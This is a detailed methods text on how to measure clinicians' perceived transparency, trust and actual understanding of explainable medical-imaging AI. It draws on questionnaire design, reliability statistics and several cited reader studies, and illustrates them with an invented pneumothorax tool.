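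Researchers often shorten, translate or reword scales to fit their study, and the evidence supporting the original scale may not apply to the changed version. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, used an 11-item German version of the Trust in Automation Scale. A technical error removed one item, which had been reworded as "The explanation provides security". That item usually refers to the system, so the new wording measures an opinion of the explanation rather than trust in the tool.

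### Questions that fit every condition

A study with an AI-only condition cannot use questions that mention an explanation. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) prints a set of seven such items, which ask respondents to rate whether the explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed, complete and so on. A radiologist who has seen only "pneumothorax, 91%" has nothing to rate. She might skip the items, choose the middle of the scale or treat the percentage as an explanation. In each case, her answers are not comparable with those of a colleague who saw a heatmap.

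Researchers can avoid this by making the tool the subject of every item. The following four items are an illustration of how this might look for the invented pneumothorax tool, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

1. I can see how the tool reaches its outputs.
2. It is clear to me what the tool bases its outputs on.
3. The way the tool arrives at an output is hidden from me.
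4. When the tool gives an output, I can see where it came from.

A radiologist in the AI-only condition can answer all four items, probably by disagreeing with three. Item 3 is worded in the opposite direction to catch people who agree with everything. Before averaging, the researcher subtracts the answer to item 3 from 8, so that a high score means high perceived transparency. If a radiologist answers 5, 4, 3 and 6, her third answer becomes 5 and her average score is 5.

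The set leaves out "The tool shows me which part of the film mattered", which would favour the heatmap because anyone who saw one would have to agree. That question could be used to check that readers noticed the display, but it should not count towards the score. The set also leaves out "I understand the tool's decisions", which measures perceived understanding and needs a separate score.

Trust items should also be kept separate from the transparency items, preferably on their own page. Suitable items would be "I can depend on the tool when I read chest X-rays" and "I am wary of the tool's outputs", with the second reverse-scored. If researchers combined these scores with those from the four transparency items, a heatmap that raised perceived transparency but lowered trust could leave the total unchanged. A heatmap can have both effects because clinicians who see more of how a tool works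 may also see more of its flaws.

Nobody has validated these four items. A team that prefers items that have been used before could start with seven that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list from a study of the RadiologyAI prototype. All seven are about the system, such as "The logic of RadiologyAI was clear to me", so they would fit an AI-only condition. The set mixes items about seeing how the system works with items about understanding it, so researchers would need to decide which items belong to which score.

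### Leading and double questions

The appendix to the 2025 review is a useful collection of questions that healthcare researchers have asked participants. Many are good, but the ones below would cause problems when comparing conditions.

| Item from the review | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Seeing the explanation of prediction makes the system more transparent" | Invites agreement with the result that the study should test | "I can see how the tool reaches its outputs", in every condition |
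| "XAI increases clinicians' trust in machine decisions" | Suggests a direction, and is about clinicians in general | "I can depend on the tool's outputs" |
| "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results" | Combines trust with one possible reason for it | A trust item, followed by an open question about reasons |
| "The interpretations are clear, and I understand the reasoning" | Contains two questions | Two items |
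| "I was insecure, discouraged, and stressed while using the system" | Contains three questions | One item for each feeling that matters |

The leading wording of the first item in the table is damaging because participants have to make the comparison in their heads. A clinician who never used the system without its explanation has no basis for saying that the explanation made it more transparent, but will probably have an opinion anyway. A researcher can instead ask a neutral question in both conditions and calculate the difference.

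Problems with double questions are harder to notice. Someone who finds the display clear but cannot follow the reasoning behind the prediction has no accurate way to answer the fourth item. This combination is common enough that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues separate understanding an explanation from understanding the model. One study they reviewed measured both for CORONET, a tool that recommends how to manage patients. Participants rated whether a bar plot was easy to interpret and whether they understood when and why CORONET might give a wrong recommendation. In another study, most clinicians could read the charts and name the most influential factors, yet still felt that the system had not explained its diagnosis. Good ratings for a display's clarity are therefore weak evidence that clinicians find the model transparent.

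Some teams rely on a single question. In their glioma study, Jin and colleagues measured trust by asking only "What is your trust level in this AI model?" A single question is quick for busy surgeons to answer, and everyone knows roughly what trust means. But if some participants take the question to be about accuracy and others about safety, the researcher has no other item that could reveal the difference. Words such as "transparent" are riskier still, because a clinician may apply them to the company's paperwork or the screen layout.

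### What Cronbach's alpha shows

When a scale has several items, researchers usually report how consistently people answered them. The standard figure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and a variance is a measure of how much people's answers differ. Suppose that a group of radiologists answers the four transparency items, that each item has a variance of 1, and that their total scores have a variance of 10. These numbers are invented. Then:

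α = 4 ÷ 3 × (1 − 4 ÷ 10) = 4 ÷ 3 × 0.6 = 0.80

The variance of the total depends on how strongly the items correlate. If the four items were uncorrelated, it would be the sum of the item variances, 4, and alpha would be 0. If each respondent scored the same on all four items, it would be 16 and alpha would be 1. A variance of 10 is halfway between and corresponds to an average correlation of 0.5 between pairs of items. By the convention in the 2026 teamwork paper, an alpha of 0.80 just counts as good, and values from 0.7 to just below 0.80 are acceptable.

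Alpha does not establish that the items measure one thing. Two of the four items could be about transparency and two about trust, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and 0.3 between items from different pairs. The average correlation would still be 0.5, the variance of the total would still be 10 and alpha would still be 0.80, although the questionnaire would measure two different attitudes. To detect this, researchers have to look at the individual correlations or run a factor analysis, which finds groups of items that vary together. Factor analysis needs more respondents than most studies of clinicians can recruit, so it is better to run it in an earlier survey.

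Alpha also rises with the number of items. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.2 have an alpha of 0.83, slightly higher than the four items in the example. Four versions of the same sentence would have a higher alpha than either set, but would cover less of the concept being measured.

Alpha also does not show that the scale measures transparency. Clinicians could answer all four transparency items according to how much they like the tool, and their answers would still be consistent. Validity requires other evidence. For example, scores should rise when a tool actually reveals more of its workings, and they should differ from scores on a trust scale.

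Researchers should calculate Cronbach's alpha separately for each condition. If they pool the answers and clinicians rate every item higher with a heatmap, that difference alone makes the items appear correlated.

### Satisfaction with five surgical displays

A study of pituitary surgery shows how a reliable scale can still leave the question of transparency open. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surveyed 47 neurosurgeons from 12 countries, 32 of them consultants or attending surgeons. Each saw a still image from an operation, in which coloured outlines marked the anatomical structures that an AI had supposedly identified. Five displays accompanied the outlines in random order:

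- The certainty map coloured each area by how sure the model was.
- The certainty score gave a percentage for each structure.
- The scene similarity score showed how closely the image resembled the model's training images.
- The nearest-neighbours display added two similar training images.
- The saliency map coloured the regions that had mattered most to the model.

The surgeons rated each display on a five-item version of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They then ranked the five displays together with the plain outlines, which were equivalent to an AI-only condition.

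| Display | Mean of five items | "I understand how the AI works" | Shows how accurate the prediction is | Ranked significantly above plain outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | 4.18 | 4.00 | 4.32 | Yes |
| Certainty score | 4.08 | 3.85 | 4.38 | Yes |
| Scene similarity score | 3.80 | 3.70 | 4.11 | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.68 | 3.83 | 3.64 | No |
| Saliency map | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.53 | No |

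Alpha was between 0.88 and 0.92 for every display, which Khan and colleagues took as support for averaging the five items. But the average hides differences between the items. The displays differed most on whether they conveyed accuracy, with 0.85 points between the highest and lowest scores. On understanding how the AI works, the item closest to transparency, the gap was only 0.38, and the nearest-neighbours display scored within 0.02 points of the certainty display. The surgeons' preference for certainty displays seems to have more to do with knowing when to be careful than with seeing how the model works. One surgeon said of the saliency map, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

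The saliency map's mean satisfaction score of 3.62 looks mildly favourable on a five-point scale, but the plain outlines have no score to compare it with, because the items were about an "explanatory technique" and the outlines came without one. Khan and colleagues could compare the explanations with this baseline only through the ranking, which captures preference, not perceived transparency. The surgeons did not rank the saliency map or the nearest neighbours significantly above the outlines alone, though the p-value for the saliency map was 0.071, so a modest preference remains possible.

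The displays were also illustrations that Khan and colleagues drew with presentation and image-editing software. They chose plausible values and explained in text what each display was meant to convey. Surgeons who agreed that they understood how the AI works were therefore judging a concept.

### When to ask

The timing of a questionnaire can determine whether a study finds an effect. Researchers can administer it after each case, at the end of each condition, or repeatedly over a longer period.

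Questions after each case record clinicians' reactions to particular outputs, including the tool's errors, before they forget them. But they also interrupt the reading and remind clinicians to pay attention to the explanation, which they might otherwise ignore. With 40 films, asking the four transparency items each time would require 160 answers per clinician. A reasonable compromise is to ask a single item after each case, such as "I can see how the tool reached this output", and give the complete scale at the end of each condition, before clinicians see the next one.

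*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) reports two experiments that show how much timing matters. The participants were psychology students and other undergraduates, not clinicians. They played patients consulting an invented diagnostic system called MediBot over six simulated weeks, which took about 20 minutes. MediBot first gave the most likely diagnosis, which was wrong, and later corrected it to coeliac disease. Participants rated their satisfaction, trust and four other qualities every simulated week.

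The first experiment divided 80 students into three groups. One group saw a chart and a text each week that justified the current diagnosis. Another received a tutorial at the start on how MediBot works, including an example in which its first diagnosis is wrong. A control group received no explanations. The weekly justifications helped most around the time MediBot changed its diagnosis. The tutorial did not affect the weekly ratings, but at the end both explanation groups agreed more than the control group that MediBot was eliminating diagnoses systematically and that they understood why it had changed its diagnosis.

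Alam and Mueller write that the tutorial did better than the weekly justifications on some of these final ratings, but their pairwise tests found no significant difference between the two. The safer reading is that both types of explanation improved perceived understanding at the end. The tutorial would have looked useless if Alam and Mueller had asked only about satisfaction during the consultation.

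The second experiment had 113 students and compared no explanation with a written rationale, a rationale with charts and a rationale with example cases. Alam and Mueller combined the weeks into three periods:

| Period | Differences in the ratings |
|---|---|
| Initial diagnosis | Almost none; examples were above no explanation for perceived accuracy |
| Change of diagnosis | Charts and examples were above both other groups for satisfaction, sufficiency, completeness and accuracy, and above no explanation for trust |
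| Final diagnosis | None |

A single questionnaire at the end would have shown no effect of explanations on any of the six ratings, because by then MediBot had solved the case and all the participants were pleased with it.

In both experiments, some questions did not fit every condition. The students rated qualities of MediBot's explanations, but the control groups had received none and may have rated the diagnosis or the advice instead. The differences between groups might therefore be partly due to how each group read the questions.

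Students who pretend to be ill are a poor guide to how much an explanation would influence a radiologist, but the lesson about timing applies more generally. A reader study could miss the moments when an explanation matters if the tool is always right or if readers answer only after a run of easy films. Researchers should include films on which the tool fails and compare the single-item ratings after those films with the ratings after the rest.

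### Trust before and after seven CT scans

In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) tracked trust over time as participants looked for lung nodules (small spots that can be an early sign of cancer) on CT scans. The 20 participants, 17 radiologists (including one nuclear radiologist) and 3 residents, came from seven Dutch hospitals.

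All participants began with a tutorial on the AI's abilities and typical mistakes. Half only received the information, and the other half also answered questions about it and got feedback. Each participant then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI. In the black-box version, the AI marked nodules, classified them as benign or malignant and indicated its confidence. The explained version added each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location. The two tutorials and two versions of the output made four groups of five participants.

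Participants completed a trust questionnaire before and after the tutorial, and again after the last scan. They rated 12 statements, such as "This model is trustworthy", on a five-point scale. The statements were about the model, so they suited both versions of the output. At the same three points, participants answered 11 factual questions about what the AI could and could not do.

The average number of correct answers rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it. Both tutorials raised scores, with no significant difference between them, and scores did not improve further after participants used the AI on seven scans. Trust did not change significantly in the sample as a whole or in the black-box group. In the group with explanations, it fell between the tutorial and the end of the session (p = 0.02), and this change differed significantly from that in the black-box group (p = 0.03).

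Ewals and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Participants' comments suggest why the result differed. Some radiologists noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules with similar listed characteristics, and the reasoning still felt like a black box to them. Ewals and colleagues point out that lower trust may have been appropriate, since the model's performance could be inconsistent.

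However, two expert radiologists, not the AI, had written the listed characteristics, and the participants did not know this. The model may have responded to nodule features that the experts did not list, so the apparent inconsistency could come from pairing the model's predictions with the experts' descriptions. The result shows that an explanation can lower trust when it seems not to support the prediction, but it does not show how radiologists would react to the model's real reasons.

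The radiologists' decisions did not clearly reflect the fall in trust. After seeing the AI output, they changed the number of nodules in 27 of 140 assessments, the estimated probability of cancer in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12, and these rates did not differ significantly between the two versions. Their confidence in the nodules they had reported changed in 82 assessments and rose in 75 of these. A radiologist can thus become more confident in a diagnosis while trusting the tool less, so a questionnaire needs separate items for confidence and trust.

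With ten people for each version of the output, the study could detect only large effects. Ewals and colleagues based their sample size for trust on a difference of 2.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a questionnaire. Finding no other differences is therefore weak evidence that none existed. They also did not ask how transparent the AI seemed. Perceived transparency may have risen in the group given explanations while trust fell, or both may have fallen. Four more questions at each of the three points would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

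### Demand effects and interviews

Participants in any experiment form an idea of what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Demand effects are a particular risk in studies of explanations because the purpose is easy to guess. For example, a radiologist who uses a tool without a heatmap in the morning and with one in the afternoon can easily tell that the questions about transparency are meant to test the heatmap.

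Researchers can make the comparison less obvious by using a between-reader design, giving the versions neutral names such as "version A", and mixing a few questions on matters like speed and screen layout with those on transparency. Clinicians should answer anonymously, and ideally the people who built the tool should not collect the answers. A placebo explanation also helps, because both groups then believe they have received an explanation and any wish to please should affect them equally.

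The direction of a result can also help show whether participants' wish to please the researchers explains it. In the lung-nodule study, the researchers expected explanations to raise trust, so a wish to please them would have worked against the fall they found. The surgical survey is harder to judge because Khan and colleagues offered participants credit as collaborating authors. This gave surgeons no reason to prefer one display over another, but it may have led them to rate all five more generously.

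Interviews can reveal problems that ratings would not. Before the main study, a researcher can ask a few clinicians to think aloud as they answer the draft items. If one takes "what the tool bases its outputs on" to mean the training data and another takes it to mean the heatmap, the item needs rewording. After the study, interviews can help explain the scores. Ewals and colleagues found that trust fell, and the radiologists' comments pointed to mismatched predictions as a possible reason. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that studies combining ratings with interviews or other qualitative methods covered almost seven aspects of the user's experience on average, compared with about four in purely quantitative studies.

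Interviews are a poor way to measure the size of an effect, because people mention what comes to mind, and the interviewer's follow-up questions influence this. The analysis also depends on who sorts the comments into themes. In the surgical survey, one researcher sorted them alone, which Khan and colleagues considered sufficient because the written comments were short and technical. For longer interviews, a second person should code the material independently. The interview should come after the last questionnaire, because discussing heatmaps reveals to clinicians which part of the tool the researchers care about.

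## Testing what clinicians actually understand about the model

A radiologist can strongly agree that she sees how a tool reaches its outputs and still be unable to predict what it will do with the next film. Testing whether she can requires a task whose correct answers come from the model's behaviour, and few researchers set one. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that the 33 healthcare studies that measured understanding mostly relied on users' self-reports, and that only two teams had used a questionnaire to test what users knew. The gap is even more basic in imaging research. *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 68 papers on transparent models for medical images and found that only three included an evaluation with the intended users.

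### Six tests and what they miss

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 papers with user studies and describes the tasks researchers use to test understanding, most often in finance. The table applies four of these tasks to the invented pneumothorax tool and adds reading questions and a written account.

| Test | Task for the radiologist (illustration) | What a good score indicates | What it can miss |
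|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict whether the tool will output "pneumothorax" for a new film | She can anticipate outputs | The reason for an output |
| Image edits | Predict whether the probability will rise, fall or stay the same if the drain is erased | She knows what the output depends on | Behaviour on real films, which differ in many ways at once |
| Failure prediction | Predict whether the tool will be right about a film | She knows when to doubt it | Why it fails |
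| Naming features | Divide 100 points among the features that drive the outputs | She knows which cues matter | How the cues combine |
| Reading questions | Say what red or "91%" means on the screen | She can read the display | Anything about the model that the display leaves out |
| Written account | Explain how the tool works and where it fails | She has a coherent picture of the tool | Knowledge that she can use but not put into words |

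Most of these tests work best in two phases. In the learning phase, two groups of radiologists might review 30 films with the tool's outputs, and one group would also see heatmaps. In the test phase, both groups would answer the same questions about new films, with the outputs and heatmaps hidden. Researchers would get the answer key by running those films through the model beforehand. If the heatmap group scored higher, its members would have learned something from the heatmaps that the other group had not learned from the outputs alone.

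### How to score well without understanding the tool

Forward simulation can overstate how well people understand a tool. This is a bigger problem with radiologists than with lay people, because radiologists can predict many of the tool's outputs by reading the films themselves. Suppose a test contains 20 films and the tool is right on 16. A radiologist who reads every film correctly and assumes the tool will agree with her will correctly predict 16 of its 20 outputs. Her score reflects her own skill and the tool's accuracy, but she may know nothing about how the tool works.

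If the researchers choose 10 films on which the tool is right and 10 on which it is wrong, her strategy scores 10 of 20, the average score from guessing. A colleague who has noticed that the tool responds to chest drains and uses them to predict its answers might score 18 on either set.

| Strategy (illustration) | Tool right on 16 of 20 | Tool right on 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the true diagnosis, always known | 16 | 10 |
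| Predict one's own diagnosis, right 90% of the time | 14.8 on average | 10 on average |
| Predict from the drain | 18 | 18 |

The first set barely separates insight from radiological skill, while the second separates them by eight films. The averages in the middle row come from a formula for yes-or-no outputs:

expected score = n × [a × d + (1 − a) × (1 − d)]

Here n is the number of films, a is the share the tool gets right and d is the share the radiologist gets right. She predicts the tool's output correctly when both are right or both are wrong. If a is one half, her expected score is n ÷ 2 whatever d is, so specialists and residents start from the same baseline.

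The formula assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, which is optimistic because both can miss a faint pneumothorax. If she shares three of the tool's ten errors and reads every other film correctly, her own diagnoses match 13 of its outputs. Researchers should therefore ask each radiologist to diagnose the test films, ideally in a separate session, and report how many of the tool's outputs those diagnoses match. Her score is evidence of insight into the tool only to the extent that it exceeds this number.

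A test with enough errors can still fail if the tool's outputs are lopsided. Suppose the ten errors are all missed pneumothoraces and the ten correct outputs are all for healthy lungs. The tool has then output "no pneumothorax" 20 times, and anyone who always predicts that answer gets full marks. Using five correct positives, five correct negatives, five false alarms and five misses would prevent this. Researchers should also report scores on correct and wrong outputs separately. A radiologist who always predicts the true diagnosis gets 10 out of 10 on the correct outputs and 0 out of 10 on the wrong ones, but a total of 10 out of 20 doesn't show that difference.

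A test that oversamples the tool's errors makes it look less accurate than it is. Radiologists who learn the answers as they go may conclude that the tool fails half the time, so researchers should hold back feedback until the end and collect trust ratings before giving it.

The display can also invalidate the test by revealing the model's output. If the tool puts a warm-colored patch on positive films and leaves negative ones blank, clinicians who see the display for the test film can read off the output. Researchers should hide such explanations unless they only want to know whether clinicians can infer an output from its explanation, which tests the display rather than clinicians' understanding of the model.

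### Eight participants and a pneumothorax model

*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the few forward-simulation tests with doctors. The participants were seven radiology residents, with three years' experience on average, and one medical student, although Chen and colleagues describe them as eight radiologists.

The model estimated the probability of pneumothorax at every pixel of a chest X-ray, then classified the film according to how many pixels had a high probability. It was about 90% accurate, but Folke and colleagues chose eight test films on which it was right only half the time, with two true positives, two true negatives, two false positives and two false negatives.

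For each film, the participant first gave a diagnosis on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant then studied four other films (a true positive, a true negative, a false positive and a false negative), each shown with its true diagnosis, the model's classification and a highlighted map. Finally, the participant saw the highlighted map of the test film, predicted the model's classification and learned whether the prediction was correct.

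Participants correctly predicted six of the AI's eight classifications on average, and individual scores ranged from five to seven. Someone who always predicted the true diagnosis would have scored four. One person guessing at random would score six or more about one time in seven, but eight people guessing would almost never all score at least five. Folke and colleagues expected participants to assume that the AI shared their diagnosis, so they adjusted for each participant's own diagnosis. The AI's actual classification still helped explain the predictions, so participants were not simply assuming that the AI agreed with them.

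It is less certain what participants had understood about the model, because the screen partly showed the answer. The highlighted map displayed the same pixel probabilities that the model used to classify the film, with white for 1 and black for 0. A participant who saw a large bright area had good reason to predict "pneumothorax" without knowing more about the model. The four example films also gave clues to the answer. Folke and colleagues chose them using Bayesian Teaching, a method that searches for examples that lead a learner to a chosen conclusion. Here the learner was a copy of the classifier fitted to only the four examples, and the conclusion was the model's classification of the test film. The software considered 10,000 sets of four and kept those from which the learner reached that classification with near certainty.

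The examples and the map were both tied to the output that participants had to predict. The trainees' success shows that they could use this material to work out the model's answer for the film in front of them, but not that they could have predicted its answer for another film without it. No one made predictions without explanations, so the study can't establish how much the explanations helped, although Folke and colleagues conclude that they did help. A stronger study would show examples and maps only during learning, test everyone on films alone, and include a group that had seen the examples without maps.

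In the second part of the study, participants saw the model's classification of 16 more films and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images, a task that resembles failure prediction. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right (72%) and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong (39%). Adding example films to the map made no reliable difference.

Much of this success came from participants' own reading of the films. They mainly certified the AI when they agreed with its diagnosis, and they gave agreement as a reason for 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications. There were a few signs that some participants had also learned about the model. They refused to certify the AI on a film it had got right because it had done badly on similar cases, such as lungs with earlier surgery.

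### Changing the image

Forward simulation can't show whether clinicians know which of two features drives the model's output when those features usually occur together. If nearly every film with a pneumothorax also shows a chest drain, a radiologist can predict the outputs well while attributing them to the wrong feature. Researchers can test for this by editing one feature in a film, asking clinicians to predict the model's output for the edited version, and then running the model on it.

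For the invented tool, the results might look like this, starting from a film with both air and a drain and a probability of 91%:

| Edit (illustration) | New output | Prediction from clinical knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the drain, keep the air | 14% | Little change |
| Erase the air, keep the drain | 88% | Large fall |
| Erase both | 6% | Large fall |
| Retouch a patch of background | 90% | No change |

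Someone who assumes that the tool works like a radiologist gets the last two right and the first two wrong. Forward simulation has the same problem, and the remedy is again to include enough edits for which clinical knowledge gives the wrong answer, and to report the score that clinical knowledge alone would achieve. The retouched background tests whether the editing itself affects the output. If that film's output had dropped to 50%, the tool would be reacting to traces of the editing software, and the answers for the other edits would be unreliable.

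Researchers can also reverse the task by giving clinicians a target output and asking what they would change to reach it. A question such as "What is the smallest change that would turn this result negative?" is harder to guess correctly than a choice between "rise", "fall" and "no change".

Harder tasks take time that clinicians may not have. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations? (2025)*, a non-medical study of systems that make recommendations to groups, used three kinds of test. Participants took nearly two minutes on average to answer each counterfactual question, compared with about 50 seconds to simulate the model and under 40 seconds to spot an error. They also did worst on the counterfactual questions, perhaps because each required several simulations in a row. They did best at spotting errors, but those questions had two possible answers, while the others had at least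 four.

Before comparing such scores, researchers need to allow for guessing:

corrected score = (share correct − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

If clinicians scored 60% on both a two-option test and a four-option test, their scores corrected for guessing would be 0.20 and 0.47, so the second result would show considerably more knowledge. Even corrected scores can differ because the tests measure different things, and the recommendation study suggests using several tests.

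### Naming the features that matter

In the simplest test, clinicians see an explanation and name the three factors that most influenced the model's output. If the explanation is still on the screen, they can read the answer off it without understanding the model, so the question only tests whether they understand the explanation.

A measure called error in understanding goes further by comparing people's beliefs with the model. It comes from Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, a study of explanations of heart disease risk for people without formal medical training. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list it with a companion measure:

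- Error in understanding is the difference between the importance of each feature in the model and the importance that a person gives it after seeing the explanation.
- Change in mental model is the difference between the importance that the person gives each feature before and after seeing the explanation.

This example shows one simple way to calculate them for the pneumothorax tool. Two radiologists each divide 100 points among four features, before and after using the tool with an explanation. They start with the same beliefs, but one sees a faithful explanation and the other a misleading one. For each comparison, the researcher adds up the absolute differences in points across the four features.

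| | Drain | Pleural line | Lung markings | Other | Change in mental model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 | | |
| Both radiologists before | 5 | 60 | 30 | 5 | | 110 |
| After the faithful explanation | 35 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| After the misleading explanation | 0 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 130 |

For example, the error after the faithful explanation is 25 + 15 + 10 + 0 = 50. Both radiologists changed their answers by 60 points, but only one moved towards the model. Reporting only the amount of change would make the two explanations look equally effective. Researchers need to question radiologists before the explanation as well as after it, because a final error of 50 could reflect a large improvement or none.

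The measure suits a decision tree, whose rules show which variables it uses. A deep network that reads X-rays has no such rules. Researchers could estimate which features it uses by erasing each one from many films and recording the average change in output, provided the edits are realistic. They should not score clinicians' answers against the heatmap they are evaluating. If the heatmap highlighted the pleural line but the chest drain determined the output, a radiologist who believed the heatmap would get a perfect score despite misunderstanding the model.

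Knowing which features matter to a model may not be enough to predict its output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online test of this with lay participants and an image classifier. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces an output back through the network to the pixels. They helped participants learn some of the image features the network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. Alqaraawi and colleagues argued that researchers should look beyond explanations of single images. The experiment is six years old and did not involve clinicians, so it is weak evidence of how a radiologist would do with a current display, but it is a good reason not to substitute a feature test for forward simulation.

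Other explanations do not reliably help people predict a system's behaviour either. *Features of Explainability (2022)*, a study outside imaging, cites one experiment in which several types of explanation helped and another in which explanations based on rules or examples did not.

### Reading the display and describing the tool

Clinicians can't learn much from a heatmap if they misread its colours. A reading question for the invented tool might be:

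*What does a red area on the heatmap mean?*
*(a) Pneumothorax is probably located there.*
*(b) That area contributed strongly to the tool's output.*
*(c) The tool is very certain about that area.*

For a Grad-CAM map, the correct answer is (b). For the map in the pneumothorax study by Folke and colleagues, (a) would be closer, because brightness showed the estimated probability of disease at each pixel. The two maps could look alike, so researchers have to base the correct answer on the method, not on common usage. Similarly, many clinicians will take "91%" to mean that 91 of 100 such patients have the disease, which is justified only if somebody has checked that the tool's scores match real frequencies.

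Reading questions help explain why a study failed. If the heatmap group does no better at forward simulation and most of its members chose (a) for a Grad-CAM map, the problem may lie in the training or the legend. Full marks show only that clinicians can read the display. Researchers should report these scores separately, especially since the AI-only group has no heatmap to read.

Clinicians' written answers can reveal ideas that no multiple-choice question anticipates. After the learning phase, researchers might ask, "What does the tool respond to on a film, and when would you expect it to be wrong?" Before reading any answers, they should list the facts about the model that earn points, each confirmed by tests on the model, and decide how to treat false claims. For the invented tool, a clinician might earn two points for saying that drains raise the output and one for saying that the tool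 misses untreated cases, but none for describing how radiologists recognise a pneumothorax, however fluently.

Two raters should score each account without knowing which display its author saw, so someone else first has to replace phrases that would reveal it, such as "the red patch". The correction for guessing also works for agreement between raters, where it is called Cohen's kappa. If two raters judge whether each of 40 accounts identifies the drain, and each says yes to half, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 34 accounts, or 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

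Written accounts favour people who write well and have time to write. A busy surgeon who writes only "looks at the tube" may know as much as a colleague who writes a page. Accounts are therefore better used to interpret the other test scores than as the main outcome.

### Predicting outputs or knowing when the tool fails

Clinicians may not need to predict a tool's outputs, since the tool displays them, but they do need to know when to doubt them. Rong and colleagues cite two points from earlier work that support this objection. Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, is reasonable only if the model is simple enough for a person to simulate, and a test should preserve the essence of the real task. A deep network with millions of weights hardly meets the first condition, and deciding whether to accept a displayed result is closer to clinical work than predicting a hidden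 one.

Failure prediction can also mislead, because a radiologist can often spot a wrong output by reading the film, without understanding the tool, as the certification task showed. Researchers can remove that advantage by telling everyone the true diagnosis and hiding the output. For example, clinicians can't answer "This patient has a pneumothorax. Will the tool detect it?" by diagnosing the patient. For a yes-or-no tool, this is also forward simulation, since anyone who knows the true diagnosis and whether the tool will be right also knows its output. The two tests differ only when clinicians have to work out the diagnosis themselves.

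The score should account for false alarms. Suppose the tool fails on 10 of 20 films, and a radiologist expects it to fail on 8, of which 6 are actual failures. She has identified 60% of the failures and wrongly doubted 20% of the correct outputs. The difference of 40 percentage points measures how well she distinguishes failures from correct outputs. It would be zero for someone who doubted the tool on every film or on none.

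The best argument for testing whether clinicians know what causes a model's failures, as well as when it fails, is that a list of known failures includes only those somebody has noticed. A radiologist may learn that the invented tool misses pneumothoraces in the emergency department. If she doesn't know that it responds to chest drains, she has no reason to expect a false alarm on the ward when a patient still has a drain after the lung has healed. A colleague who knows the cause can predict both errors. Researchers can test for this understanding by leaving one type of failure out of the learning phase and including it in the test.

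For most diagnostic tools, the best main test of understanding seems to be whether clinicians can predict which films the tool will get wrong, given a balanced set of films and the true diagnosis for each. Clinicians can use this knowledge, and the test does not require them to simulate a network. A manufacturer that claims clinicians can see *why* the tool reaches its outputs should also have to show that clinicians can predict how edits to an image will affect those outputs.

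If knowing when the tool fails is enough, a page of instructions could be a simpler alternative to an explanation interface. It could tell radiologists, for example, that the tool misses untreated pneumothoraces. In the lung-nodule study by Ewals and colleagues, participants learned more facts about the AI from the tutorial than from using it. A study of actual understanding should therefore give the AI-only group the same written information about known failures as the group with heatmaps. Otherwise, researchers may credit the heatmaps with teaching something that participants could have learned just as well from written instructions.

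## The gap between perceived and actual understanding

A radiologist who wrongly believes she can tell when a tool will fail has less reason to guard against its failures by reading every film carefully than one who knows she can't tell. To find out whether an explanation interface creates this false confidence, researchers have to measure perceived and actual understanding in the same clinicians and in the same units.

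### Estimate first, then take the test

A simple method is to ask clinicians, just before a forward-simulation test of 20 films, how many of the tool's outputs they expect to predict correctly. The gap is the estimate minus the score. In this illustration, two groups of radiologists learn about the invented pneumothorax tool from the same films, and only one group sees heatmaps:

| Average out of 20 (illustration) | Estimate | Score | Gap |
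|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| With heatmaps | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Difference | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The heatmaps raised perceived understanding by 4 and actual understanding by 1, so the gap grew by 3. Researchers needed both measures to see that the heatmap group had become worse at judging its own knowledge. With only the estimates, they would have reported a large benefit, and with only the scores, a small one.

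The difference between the groups is more informative than the gap in either one. Guessing scores 10 on average on a balanced set of films, so few people will estimate less than 10, and someone who knows nothing about the tool can only overestimate their score. That alone could produce the gap of 2 in the AI-only group. Scores from guessing also have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a gap of 2 or 3 for one radiologist means little.

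Researchers should also tell both groups before the test that the tool is wrong on unusually many of the films and that guessing would score about 10. Otherwise, a radiologist who expects the tool to be right nine times in ten might plan to predict that it will agree with her every time, and estimate that she will score 17. If the tool is wrong on half the films, she would score about 10, and the gap of 7 would come from a reasonable assumption about the test.

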